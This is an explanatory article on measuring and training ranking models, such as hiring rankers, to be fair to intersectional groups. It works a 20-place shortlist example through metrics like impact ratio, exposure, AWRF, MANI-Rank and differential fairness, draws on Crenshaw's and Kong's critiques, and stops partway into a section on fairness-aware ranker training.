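# Training ranking models to be fair to intersectional groups, and who sets the fairness threshold

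## Ranked lists, overlapping groups and the fairness threshold

A ranking model, or ranker, is a program that puts items in order. Search engines rank web pages, online shops rank products, and recruitment platforms rank people. When a few hundred people apply for a job, for example, the software sorts their applications so that the recruiter reads the most promising ones first. Many rankers learn to do this from past examples, a technique called learning to rank.

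A recruiter may never get to the bottom of a ranked list of candidates, so the order affects who gets an interview. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for ways to make rankers fair with respect to protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender or ethnicity on which the law or the system's owner forbids unfair treatment. More recently, researchers have also studied intersectional groups, whose members share a combination of values on two or more protected attributes, such as women of an ethnic minority. All of these methods involve disparities, which are measured differences in outcome between groups, and somebody has to decide how much disparity is too much.

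### How a ranker learns an order

A ranking model is trained on candidates whose quality has already been recorded. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) illustrate this in *Fairness in Ranking* with eight college applicants. Each applicant has features (sex, race, school grades, test scores and interests drawn from an essay) and a relevance label, which is a number for how well they suit the programme. The learning algorithm fits a function from features to labels by reducing the differences between its predictions and the labels. The fitted function then scores each new applicant, and sorting the applicants from highest to lowest score produces the ranked list.

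The labels reflect how they were produced. In the survey's example, six of the eight applicants happen to be in the training data, and among those six no woman has a higher label than any man. A model trained on these six can learn to use sex as a predictor and then rank a man with a label of 6 above a woman with a label of 8.

The usual score for ranking quality is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. For the first $k$ places it is

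$$\mathrm{NDCG}@k=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG}@k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $y_i$ is the true relevance of the candidate in place $i$, and $\mathrm{IDCG}@k$ is the same sum for the best possible order. A perfect list therefore scores 1. The logarithm discounts lower places: a candidate's relevance counts in full at the top, at 63% in second place and at 29% in tenth. (Some versions use $2^{y_i}-1$ in place of $y_i$, which rewards very relevant candidates more steeply.) For the man and woman in the wrong order, NDCG comes to 0.94. That looks like a good ranking, and nothing in the formula depends on who the misplaced person was.

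In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) paid 142 online participants to shortlist one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20. If rank made no difference, half of the picks would have come from the bottom half of the list. But the share was 31% for jobs such as driver or warehouse specialist, where most applicants met the requirements, and 18% for jobs such as frontend developer, where applicants varied more. Merit presumably explains some of the preference for higher-ranked candidates, since the lists tended to put more suitable candidates higher. But the share from the bottom half also rose from 22% to 27% when the page showed full profiles at once instead of hiding details behind a click, a change unrelated to the candidates' merit.

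Researchers express this attention as exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of candidate $i$ as

$$\mathrm{Exposure}(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $N$ is the length of the list, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the ranker puts candidate $i$ in place $j$, and $v_j$ is the fraction of users who look at place $j$. The probabilities are there because a ranker can vary its order from one user to the next, so that two nearly equal candidates take turns at the top. A common choice for $v_j$ is $1/\log_2(1+j)$, the same discount as in NDCG.

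Their example has six applicants for a software job: three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. The groups differ by 0.03 in average relevance, yet average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, about 45% lower. (The paper gives the gap as 30%, which roughly fits the difference between the two groups' shares of all exposure, 64% and 36%. Per person the gap is wider.)

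Exposure can be a poor predictor of who gets selected. Fabris and colleagues built two orderings, one that moved European candidates up the list and one that moved non-European candidates up by the same amount. Where participants showed strong position bias, the first ordering left non-European candidates with a 41% lower chance of selection. The second brought the groups to within 2% of each other but gave non-European candidates no advantage. Most participants were not recruiters, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hiring department, but the asymmetry is a reason to count each group's shortlist places as well as its exposure.

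### Where fairness can enter

A developer who wants to reduce such gaps can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by rewriting candidates' features so that they reveal less about gender. In-processing adds a fairness term to the training objective, which then penalizes disparity as well as ranking errors. Post-processing reorders the finished list, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of people from some group among the first 20.

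Post-processing can guarantee a group its share of visibility, as Zehlike and colleagues point out, whereas a fairness term in training gives no guarantee about applicants the model has not yet seen. They also warn that reordering people at the point of decision may invite a legal challenge. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) write in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* that pre-processing works with any ranker but cannot remove biases the method did not account for.

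Whichever point the developer picks, the software needs a list of groups to compare. According to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025), most fair-ranking methods consider single attributes, such as race or gender. The argument for also considering combinations of attributes comes from law and predates research on fair ranking.

### Crenshaw's argument

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, by the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989), examines how American courts treated Black women who sued their employers. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a 1976 case, five Black women challenged a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in layoffs based on seniority. The court found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate, because the company had hired women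 before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another race case against General Motors. They replied that their claim was not purely about race. The court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both".

Crenshaw argued that, under this reasoning, the law protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person can be hit from one direction or several at once, and it is not always clear afterwards which driver caused the injury. Some of the harm falls specifically on Black women, and adding a figure for race to a figure for sex will not capture it. She acknowledged that not every court followed *DeGraffenreid*, but even courts that accepted such claims tended to treat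 them as unusual.

Two cases in her account are directly relevant to ranking software. The *DeGraffenreid* judge worried that protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and they do, since three genders, three races and disability status make 18 groups. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court confined a Black woman to statistics about Black women alone, which left a sample too small to show a disparity even if one existed. Finer groups expose more disparities but leave fewer people in each group to count.

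Computer scientists have adopted a simpler version of her idea. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, use "independent" for groups defined by one attribute and "intersectional" for groups defined by several, and the technical goal becomes fairness towards each intersectional group. Rus and colleagues adopt the same simplification and concede the criticism that it leaves out context and power. The simplification still captures the arithmetical part of the problem, as a small example can show.

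### A shortlist of twenty

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 25 in each of four groups: majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women. "Majority" and "minority" refer to ethnicity in the wider population, since the applicant pool is evenly split. A ranking model sorts all 100, and the top 20 make the shortlist.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Ratio to majority men |
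|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 25 | 6 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Majority women | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.83 |
| Minority men | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.83 |
| Minority women | 25 | 4 | 16% | 0.67 |

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this example, the lowest acceptable ratio is 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb. The shortlist includes nine of the 50 women (18%) and 11 of the 50 men (22%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. It also includes nine of the 50 minority applicants and 11 of the 50 majority applicants, which gives minority applicants the same ratio. An auditor who checks gender and ethnicity separately therefore passes the list on both.

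Comparing minority women with majority men gives 16% against 24%, a ratio of 0.67, so the list fails. Both single-attribute checks were correct, but they missed this shortfall because each averaged minority women with a group that did better, majority women in one check and minority men in the other.

Separate scores for gender and ethnicity can completely hide the exclusion of an intersectional group. A shortlist consisting of ten majority women and ten minority men would score a perfect 1.0 on both gender and ethnicity, despite including no minority women and no majority men. Zehlike and colleagues likewise point out that proportional representation by gender and by race is compatible with inadequate representation of Black women.

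The original shortlist, though, fails by only one place. If that place went from a majority man to a minority woman, all four groups would have five. Whether a split of 6, 5, 5 and 4 is a wrong that someone should correct or ordinary unevenness in a list of 20 depends on where the threshold is set, and the table gives no reason to set it at 0.8.

### Threshold and weight

A fairness threshold is the largest disparity, or the smallest ratio between groups, that someone accepts as fair. Papers on fair ranking contain another adjustable number, the fairness weight, usually written $\lambda$. The two are easy to confuse because a developer can use either to make a ranker stricter.

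Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, write down both. Let $U$ be the average ranking quality of a ranker $\pi$, for example its NDCG, and let $D$ be its average disparity. With a threshold $\delta$, the training problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\delta$$

so the ranker may be as good as it can be so long as disparity stays within the limit. With a weight, the problem becomes

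$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi)$$

and there is no limit anywhere in it. Disparity has a price, and training accepts more of it wherever the gain in quality is worth the price. Singh and Joachims use the second form: they choose $\lambda$, train the ranker, and compute afterwards what $\delta$ that turned out to imply.

Readers can infer very little about fairness from a weight alone. Switching the measure of disparity from fractions to percentage points makes $D$ a hundred times larger, so $\lambda$ must be a hundred times smaller to produce the same ranker. The same $\lambda$ can also leave a small disparity in one set of applicants and a large one in another, depending on how strongly relevance and group membership are associated in the data. Rus and colleagues, whose weights apply to the pre-processing step, tuned them over the values 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0. This is a normal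 way to search for a good setting, and nobody would read the 0.1 as a view about how much inequality is tolerable.

But the developer still has to decide how much disparity to accept when choosing a ranker. For example, three fairness weights might produce three rankers whose shortlists give minority women impact ratios of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83, with ranking quality falling slightly each time. A developer who chooses the third because it clears 0.8 has applied that threshold. Choosing the second for its better NDCG means accepting a ratio of 0.75, even if nobody writes that figure down.

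Requiring exact equality also sets a threshold, at zero disparity, and sometimes greatly reduces the quality of a ranking. Singh and Joachims change their job example so that the three men have relevance of about 0.8 and the three women almost none. Requiring equal average exposure produces the same mixed order as before, so roughly every second candidate is unsuitable. They expect no single definition of a fair ranking to suit every application, because a loss of quality that is acceptable in one may be unacceptable in another. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review of the field, reaches a similar view because rankings involve many parties, whose moral goals may differ.

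Overlapping groups make it harder to choose a fairness threshold. Fair-ranking rules commonly require "enough" people from protected groups near the top of the list. According to *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, there may be no principled way to decide which groups to include or how much is enough when there are many possible groups. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, add that developers often overlook the choice of how to combine the disparities between many pairs of groups into one figure. A threshold of 0.8 is much stricter when applied to the worst pair than to the average across pairs.

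Ranking models need a fairness threshold that training cannot provide. A legislator, the company that builds the model, or the people being ranked could set it, but there is no agreement on who should.

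## Measuring unfairness to intersectional groups in a ranking

A threshold of 0.8 has to apply to some measured quantity, and researchers have proposed many. Some measures are based on places on the shortlist, and others on attention or the number of rivals a candidate outranks. They also differ in whom a group is compared with. The shortlist of 20 shows how far apart the results can be. Each group had 25 applicants, and the shortlist has six majority men, five majority women, five minority men and four minority women.

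### Selection rates and pool shares

With more than two groups there are many pairs of selection rates to compare, and Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, propose reporting the worst one. If $s_g$ is the selection rate of intersectional group $g$, then

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\min_g s_g}{\max_g s_g}$$

which gives the shortlist's figure of 0.67.

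Another common measure, skew, compares a group's share of the top $k$ places with its share of the applicant pool:

$$\mathrm{Skew}_g@k=\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the pool}}$$

Minority women have 20% of the places and make up 25% of the pool, so their skew is 0.8. The list therefore passes at a threshold of 0.8, although it failed at the same threshold when their selection rate was compared with the highest group's. Skew equals a group's selection rate divided by the average rate (here, 16% divided by 20%). The average can never exceed the highest rate, so comparison with the pool is never the stricter test. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the discrepancy by dividing the lowest skew by the highest, 0.8 by 1.2, which again gives 0.67.

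An auditor could also compare minority women with everyone else. Of the other 75 applicants, 16 made the list, a rate of 21.3%, and the ratio becomes 0.75. Combining the remaining groups is convenient because many fairness tools are designed for exactly two groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) compared such two-way reductions with measures that keep every group separate. The reductions produced the most severe errors for intersectional groups. They understated some disparities, and one overstated a gap in accuracy by 0.16.

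All these figures also depend on where the list stops. Suppose the six majority men hold ranks 1 to 6, majority women and minority men alternate through ranks 7 to 16, and the four minority women hold ranks 17 to 20. A recruiter who looked at only the first 16 candidates would see no minority women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to zero.

### Attention and target mixes

Exposure measures account for order within the list. With the usual logarithmic discount, the majority men in ranks 1 to 6 have an average exposure of 0.55 and the minority women in ranks 17 to 20 have an average of 0.23, so the exposure ratio is about 0.42. If the minority women held ranks 1 to 4 and the majority men held ranks 15 to 20, the exposure ratio would be about 2.7, but the impact ratio would still be 0.67.

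The ratio of 0.42 uses averages over only the people who made the list. If we average over all 25 applicants in each group, counting those left off as zero, the ratio drops to 0.28, because a smaller proportion of the minority women made the list. Either version is defensible, but a threshold set for one can't be applied to the other.

Equal average exposure is the ranking counterpart of demographic parity, as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) notes, and it ignores how relevant the candidates are. Singh and Joachims also define a ratio that takes relevance into account. If $E_g$ is a group's average exposure and $U_g$ its average relevance, their disparate treatment ratio is

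$$\mathrm{DTR}=\frac{E_0/U_0}{E_1/U_1}$$

and 1 is the ideal. On this measure an exposure ratio of 0.42 would be perfectly fair if the minority women's average relevance were 42% of the majority men's.

Whether a measure should adjust for merit depends on where the relevance scores came from. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) argue in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that this adjustment assumes society already gives everyone equal opportunity. Poverty, racism and chronic stress can push people's recorded performance below their potential, and an adjusted measure then treats the result as legitimate. They prefer parity between groups, assuming that potential does not differ much between them, but they allow for legitimate reasons for a gap, such as applicants choosing different university departments. The disagreement is more about the relevance scores than the formula, and ranking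 data cannot settle it.

A further approach is to compare the whole distribution of exposure with a target mix. The organisers of a 2022 evaluation of search systems, described in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), scored ranked lists of Wikipedia articles in this way. Let $d_g$ be group $g$'s share of all exposure in the list, $d^*_g$ its target share, and $m_g$ the average of the two. The score, called attention-weighted rank fairness, is

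$$\mathrm{AWRF}=1-\mathrm{JS}(d,d^*)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(d,d^*)=\frac12\sum_g d_g\log_2\frac{d_g}{m_g}+\frac12\sum_g d^*_g\log_2\frac{d^*_g}{m_g}$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they do not overlap at all.

In the order described above, majority men get 47% of the exposure, majority women and minority men about 20% each, and minority women 13%. Against a target of 25% for each group, the score is 0.96. That looks excellent for a list with an exposure ratio of 0.42. In fact the score stays high under much worse treatment. If minority women got no exposure and the other three groups shared it equally, the list would still score 0.86 and so clear a threshold of 0.8. (Some software returns the square root of the divergence instead, which would make the score 0.63.)

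The organisers multiplied this score by NDCG to get a final mark, so that a system would have to do well on both. But a list that excluded minority women entirely and had a perfect NDCG could get 0.86, slightly ahead of a perfectly balanced list with an NDCG of 0.85. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) still uses the fairness score to compare models that reorder search results.

A divergence also doesn't show which group was disadvantaged. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, makes this point about a related divergence. With a target of half men and half women, the score is the same whichever sex is under-represented. The paper calls skew more suitable for identifying the affected group.

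Someone also has to choose the target. The 2022 evaluation used the midpoint between each group's share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. That rule could produce odd results in hiring. If minority women made up 25% of suitable applicants but 10% of the population, their target would be 17.5%, so the shortlist's 20% would count as slightly too many.

### Counting pairs of candidates

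Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, take every pair of candidates from different groups and check who ranks higher. For a group $G$ in a list of $n$ people, the favoured pair representation is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_G=\frac{\text{pairs in which the member of } G \text{ ranks above the non-member}}{|G|\,(n-|G|)}$$

It is 1 if the whole group sits at the top, 0 if it sits at the bottom and 0.5 if the group does as well as everyone else. The value 0.5 has the same meaning for a group of any size, which makes groups easy to compare. Two scores then summarise the gaps. Attribute rank parity (ARP) is the largest difference in FPR between groups on one attribute, and intersection rank parity (IRP) is the largest difference between intersectional groups:

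$$\mathrm{ARP}=\max_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{FPR}_{G_i}-\mathrm{FPR}_{G_j}\right|,\qquad \mathrm{IRP}=\max_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{FPR}_{I_i}-\mathrm{FPR}_{I_j}\right|$$

where the $G$s are the groups on a single attribute, such as men and women, and the $I$s are the intersectional groups. Zero is perfect parity for both. Among the 20 people on the shortlist, in the order used so far, ARP is 0.70 for gender and 0.80 for ethnicity. IRP is 1.00, its worst possible value, since majority men win all their pairs and minority women win none.

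A ranking satisfies the full MANI-Rank criterion when every ARP and the IRP are at most a threshold $\Delta$. Cachel's master's thesis of the same title (2021) gives an example in which four members of an admissions committee each rank 45 candidates. The standard way of merging their rankings, which minimises disagreements over pairs of candidates, gave an ARP of 0.81 for gender and 0.31 for race, and an IRP of 0.91. Merging them with $\Delta$ set to 0.1 lowered the scores to 0.09, 0.06 and 0.09.

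The thesis found that an attribute is only guaranteed protection if it has its own limit, even when the intersection is also limited. This is because the same IRP can occur whether a ranking separates men and women completely or not at all. If all the men among the 100 applicants rank above all the women, with ethnicities evenly mixed in each half, ARP for gender is 1, while IRP is only 0.67. If majority women and minority men are instead evenly mixed in the top half, with everyone else in the bottom half, IRP is again 0.67, but both ARPs are about zero.

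These scores give every pair equal weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. Cachel and colleagues defend this by arguing that people near the bottom can also lose something, such as part of a scholarship. Equal weighting is less suitable for a recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications. Of the 4,950 pairs among 100 applicants, 3,160 lie entirely below the shortlist, so the score can depend mostly on the order of people nobody will interview.

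### Fairness gerrymandering and group size

The list with majority women and minority men in its top half is an example of what *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls fairness gerrymandering. The paper describes a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and rejects Black women and white men. In an evenly split population, this classifier looks fair on race and on gender when each is checked separately. The earlier shortlist of ten majority women and ten minority men has the same problem. Fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it, and the researchers found milder versions after applying standard learning methods to real data.

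Averaging separate scores for each attribute can miss unfairness to intersectional groups. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) calls the mean of two single-attribute scores "intersectional", but a gerrymandered list can score perfectly on both attributes and therefore on the mean.

Measuring unfairness by a single attribute can also mislead about which groups are worse off. Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, and measured how often it predicted failure for students who passed. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so women seemed better off. But the rate was 3.9% for Black women and 1.5% for white men. Black men had the highest rate, 6.5%, and Asian women the lowest, 0.2%.

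To rule out gerrymandering, Kearns and colleagues require that for every group $g$ in a large collection

$$P(g)\times\left|P(\text{selected})-P(\text{selected}\mid g)\right|\le\gamma$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the threshold. For minority women on the shortlist, this gives 0.25 × |0.20 − 0.16| = 0.01. For women as a whole it gives 0.50 × |0.20 − 0.18|, also 0.01. The larger gap for minority women and their smaller number cancel out exactly, so this measure treats the two shortfalls as equally serious.

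Groups are weighted by size because rates in very small groups are hard to estimate. The set of groups must also be restricted, because being fair to every possible group is impossible when any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. Even then, there may be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated group is computationally intractable in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often find one in practice.

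But the weighting can make very unfair treatment look minor. Suppose 2% of applicants belong to some group, 20% of all applicants make the shortlist, and nobody from the group does. The score is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, which counts as fairer than the original shortlist's 0.01. Foulds and colleagues object that the measure gives the least weight to the minorities who most need protection, though they grant that a utilitarian could defend it, because helping a large group may raise total welfare more. With many protected attributes, almost every group is small. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), a related measure based on false positives then becomes uninformative, because the group-size term determines its value.

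### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness instead, which leaves size out. It requires that for every outcome $y$ and every pair of intersectional groups $i$ and $j$

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(y\mid i)}{P(y\mid j)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

An $\varepsilon$ of zero means identical probabilities, and larger values mean wider gaps. Foulds and colleagues based the definition on the four-fifths rule, but they set no cut-off and present $\varepsilon$ as a sliding scale. For the favourable outcome, the rule's ratio of 0.8 corresponds to $\varepsilon=-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. The shortlist's ratio of 0.67 gives about 0.41, so it fails this threshold too.

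The words "every outcome" make it stricter than the four-fifths rule, because they include rejection. Suppose an employer invites 95% of one group and 90% of another to a first interview. The impact ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the rejection rates are 5% and 10%, and a ratio of two gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69. On the original shortlist, counting rejections doesn't change $\varepsilon$, because the rejection rates of 76% and 84% are close.

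Differential fairness also protects single attributes automatically, unlike the pairwise scores in MANI-Rank. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for majority and minority women, so it always lies within the range of the intersectional rates. The same is true of rejection rates. The shortlist includes 22% of men and 18% of women, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.20 for gender, half the intersectional figure. However, $\varepsilon$ becomes infinite if nobody from one group is selected, which can easily happen by chance in a small group.

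The table below shows whether the shortlist counts as fair under each measure if the limit is 0.8 or its equivalent. The results in the two exposure-based rows apply if majority men hold the top six ranks and minority women hold the bottom four.

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate of minority women against majority men | 0.67 | Fail |
| Selection rate of minority women against all other applicants | 0.75 | Fail |
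| Minority women's share of the list against their share of the pool | 0.80 | Pass |
| Average exposure of listed minority women against listed majority men | 0.42 | Fail |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness, equal target for each group | 0.96 | Pass |
| Differential fairness, with a limit of 0.22 | 0.41 | Fail |

The MANI-Rank scores and the size-weighted measure have no natural threshold equivalent to 0.8. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the size-weighted measure and differential fairness to test chatbot-style models, notes that practitioners have no established process for choosing among such metrics. How the list is used narrows the choice somewhat. If everyone on a shortlist gets an interview, order within it hardly matters and selection rates are the obvious measure. If a recruiter calls candidates from the top until the job is filled, exposure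 is closer to what matters.

### Added-up bias and bias specific to a combination

Crenshaw argued that some harm falls specifically on Black women and is not the sum of a race effect and a sex effect. The measures above record the size of the gap between groups, regardless of its cause. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) tested whether such metrics detect the harm she described.

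They first separate the two kinds of bias. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate of good outcomes for people in both disadvantaged groups, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the rates for people in only one, and $p_{00}$ the rate for people in neither. The interaction is

$$\Delta=p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$$

For the shortlist it is 16 − 20 − 20 + 24, which is zero. Being a woman lowers the selection rate by four percentage points, belonging to the minority lowers it by four, and being both lowers it by eight. So the running example is unfair to an intersectional group but contains no intersectional discrimination in this sense. Kanubala and Valera would call this unfairness multiple discrimination.

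A slightly different list does contain an interaction. With 22 places, six for each of the other groups and four for minority women, only minority women are worse off, and $\Delta$ is −8 points. The impact ratio is still 0.67 and $\varepsilon$ is still 0.41. (The choice of scale matters as well. In ratios, the original list has a small interaction, since two separate cuts of one sixth would have left minority women with 16.7% rather than 16%.)

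Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions in which they could control the source of bias. They generated five datasets of 10,000 people with two genders and two races, and set the strength of each bias with coefficients in the decision rule. The first dataset had no bias. The second had a coefficient of 2.00 on gender alone, the third had 0.85 on gender and 0.90 on race, and the fourth had 2.00 only on the combination of gender and race. The fifth had 1.00 on gender, 0.90 on race and 1.18 on the combination. They then computed four metrics, including the size-weighted measure and measures closely related to the impact ratio, skew and differential fairness.

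All four metrics were near zero on the unbiased data. They increased in this order: bias on gender alone, bias on the combination alone, added-up biases, and both kinds together. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to added-up bias than to bias unique to a combination, so fairness audits may underestimate or miss the latter.

The datasets differ in the total amount of harm, which weakens the ordering as evidence. A bias of 2.00 on gender alone scored lowest, although the two added biases total only 1.75, presumably because gender and race could also affect education, income and savings in the simulation. Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset once and report the scores only after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. In a second test, every metric rose steadily when they strengthened the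 interaction alone, which complicates the idea that the metrics miss this kind of bias.

The experiments show that the same score can come from two separate biases or from bias confined to the combination of attributes. The difference could affect the choice of remedy. Kanubala and Valera point out that someone harmed by two separate biases can, in principle, complain about each, whereas bias confined to the combination may leave no claim under a law that considers one attribute at a time. They recommend causal methods that split a disparity into its sources. Their simulations cover yes-or-no decisions with two binary attributes, so the same pattern may not hold for exposure in a ranked list. But the arithmetic of the 22-place shortlist shows that an impact ratio cannot distinguish the two sources.

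### Is parity what intersectionality means?

The philosopher Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that equal statistics across subgroups are the wrong goal, or at least a far too narrow one.

Her first complaint is that computer scientists combine categories, such as race and gender, whereas the theory of intersectionality is about how systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, combine. She imagines a hiring algorithm trained on 25 years of a company's applications. It favours white men and marks down Asian women, because the company hardly ever promoted Asian women and many of them left. Equalising the chances of being hired corrects the algorithm's output but doesn't change how the company promotes people, so the next 25 years of data could look much the same.

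Kong also sees a dilemma in deciding which groups to compare. Thirty binary attributes produce over a billion intersectional groups, most of them empty or nearly so, and with enough attributes each person is a group of one. Stopping earlier means choosing which groups count. Kearns and colleagues limit their fairness requirement to large, structured groups, but to Kong this is gerrymandering again, since a group may be small in the data because of the oppression at issue. She also does not accept stopping at a list of legally protected attributes, because such lists leave out people the law has not yet recognised. Some people have no category in the data at all. She cites a nonbinary traveller whom airport body scanners flagged whether the operator pressed "male" or "female".

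A system's fairness score depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides people. In tests of recommendation systems, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that measured fairness worsened as groups were defined by more attributes. Recommendations that were relatively fair to intersectional groups could still be much less fair to individuals.

Kong also argues that parity is not the same as fairness, even where it is achievable. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme and each group has a one-in-three chance, so ten white men and one Black woman get in. The impact ratio is 1, which means perfect parity. But by one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States, and equal chances perpetuate that underrepresentation. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit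 two or all three of the Black women.

Even Kong grants that parity across subgroups is "a step forward". The best defence of the measures is that they can reveal a gap that single-attribute checks miss, and someone has to notice a gap before anyone can ask what caused it. Foulds and colleagues present their own criteria only as guidelines, to which legal, political and contextual considerations must be added. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes a different measurement, which tests statistically whether each group gets enough instead of whether all groups get the same.

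Kong's own remedy for the philosophy programme also uses selection rates, two out of three or three out of three. Admitting ten white men and two Black women would give Black women 17% of the places, against 9% of the applications, and a developer could enter 17% as a target mix as easily as 9%. Her objection therefore applies less to the formulas than to the assumption that parity is the right target. She wants researchers to work with the people affected to decide what fairness requires.

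## Training a ranking model with a fairness term

A developer cannot train a ranker directly on most of these measures. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, a number that sums up the model's errors. A small step changes every candidate's score slightly but usually leaves their order the same, so the impact ratio and NDCG don't change until two candidates swap places, when both jump. Between jumps the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters, so researchers replace the ranked list with something that changes smoothly.

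The four rankers below all use a fairness weight $\lambda$ or an equivalent setting, but none lets the developer enter a fairness threshold.

### DELTR and the chance of coming first

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, introduced DELTR, by their account the first method to build fairness into a ranker's training loss. It extends an older algorithm called ListNet. The model gives each candidate a score $s_i$, a weighted sum of their features, and converts the scores into probabilities of taking first place:

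$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ListNet computes the same kind of probabilities from the training labels, $P^*_i$, and penalizes the mismatch. DELTR adds a second penalty, for the gap between the average probability in the unprotected group, $\bar P_0$, and in the protected group, $\bar P_1$:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i P^*_i\log P_i+\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \bar P_0-\bar P_1\right)^2$$

In the paper, $\gamma$ is the weight. Suppose two men score 2 and 1, and two women score 1 and 0. Their chances of first place are 0.53 and 0.20 for the men, and 0.20 and 0.07 for the women. The averages are 0.37 and 0.13, so the squared gap is 0.053. If the men and women swapped scores, the penalty would be zero, because the term never penalizes an advantage for the protected group, here the women.

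Each training step moves the feature weights $w$ against the slope of the loss. While the protected group is behind, the slope of the fairness term is

$$2\left(\bar P_0-\bar P_1\right)\left(\frac{\partial \bar P_0}{\partial w}-\frac{\partial \bar P_1}{\partial w}\right)$$

so the push weakens as the gap closes and stops at parity.

The effect on ranking quality depended on why the groups differed. In one test, the ranker had to use people's emails to find experts on a topic in lists of 200 people. Zehlike and colleagues deliberately biased the training lists by placing male experts above female experts and male non-experts above female non-experts. An ordinary ranker trained on these lists put all the women at the bottom, including the experts. With a large fairness weight, DELTR gave women more exposure and put more experts in the top ten. Hiding gender from the model worked even better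 in this test.

The other tests ranked students by predicted first-year grades. Women at an engineering school had lower average grades than men, and bringing their exposure close to parity reduced ranking quality somewhat. Students from public high schools tended to earn better grades than private-school students with the same test scores. An ordinary ranker that used the type of school as an input already gave public-school students more exposure, so DELTR's penalty stayed at zero. In a sample of American law students, the ordinary ranker put every Black student in the lowest positions. DELTR moved them up, with some loss of relevance.

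The fairness weights in these tests ranged from 3,000 to 50 million. They are this large mostly because the lists are long, rather than because of an extreme commitment to fairness. Among about 675 engineering students, the average chance of coming first is 0.0015, and the square of a gap between such numbers is around a millionth.

A more serious problem is that one person can close the gap between the groups' averages. In a ranking of ten men and ten women, the average chance of first place is equal for both groups if one woman has a 50% chance, the men share the other 50%, and the remaining women have almost none. DELTR would then make no correction, even with nine of the ten women at the bottom.

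### Fair-PG-Rank and sampled rankings

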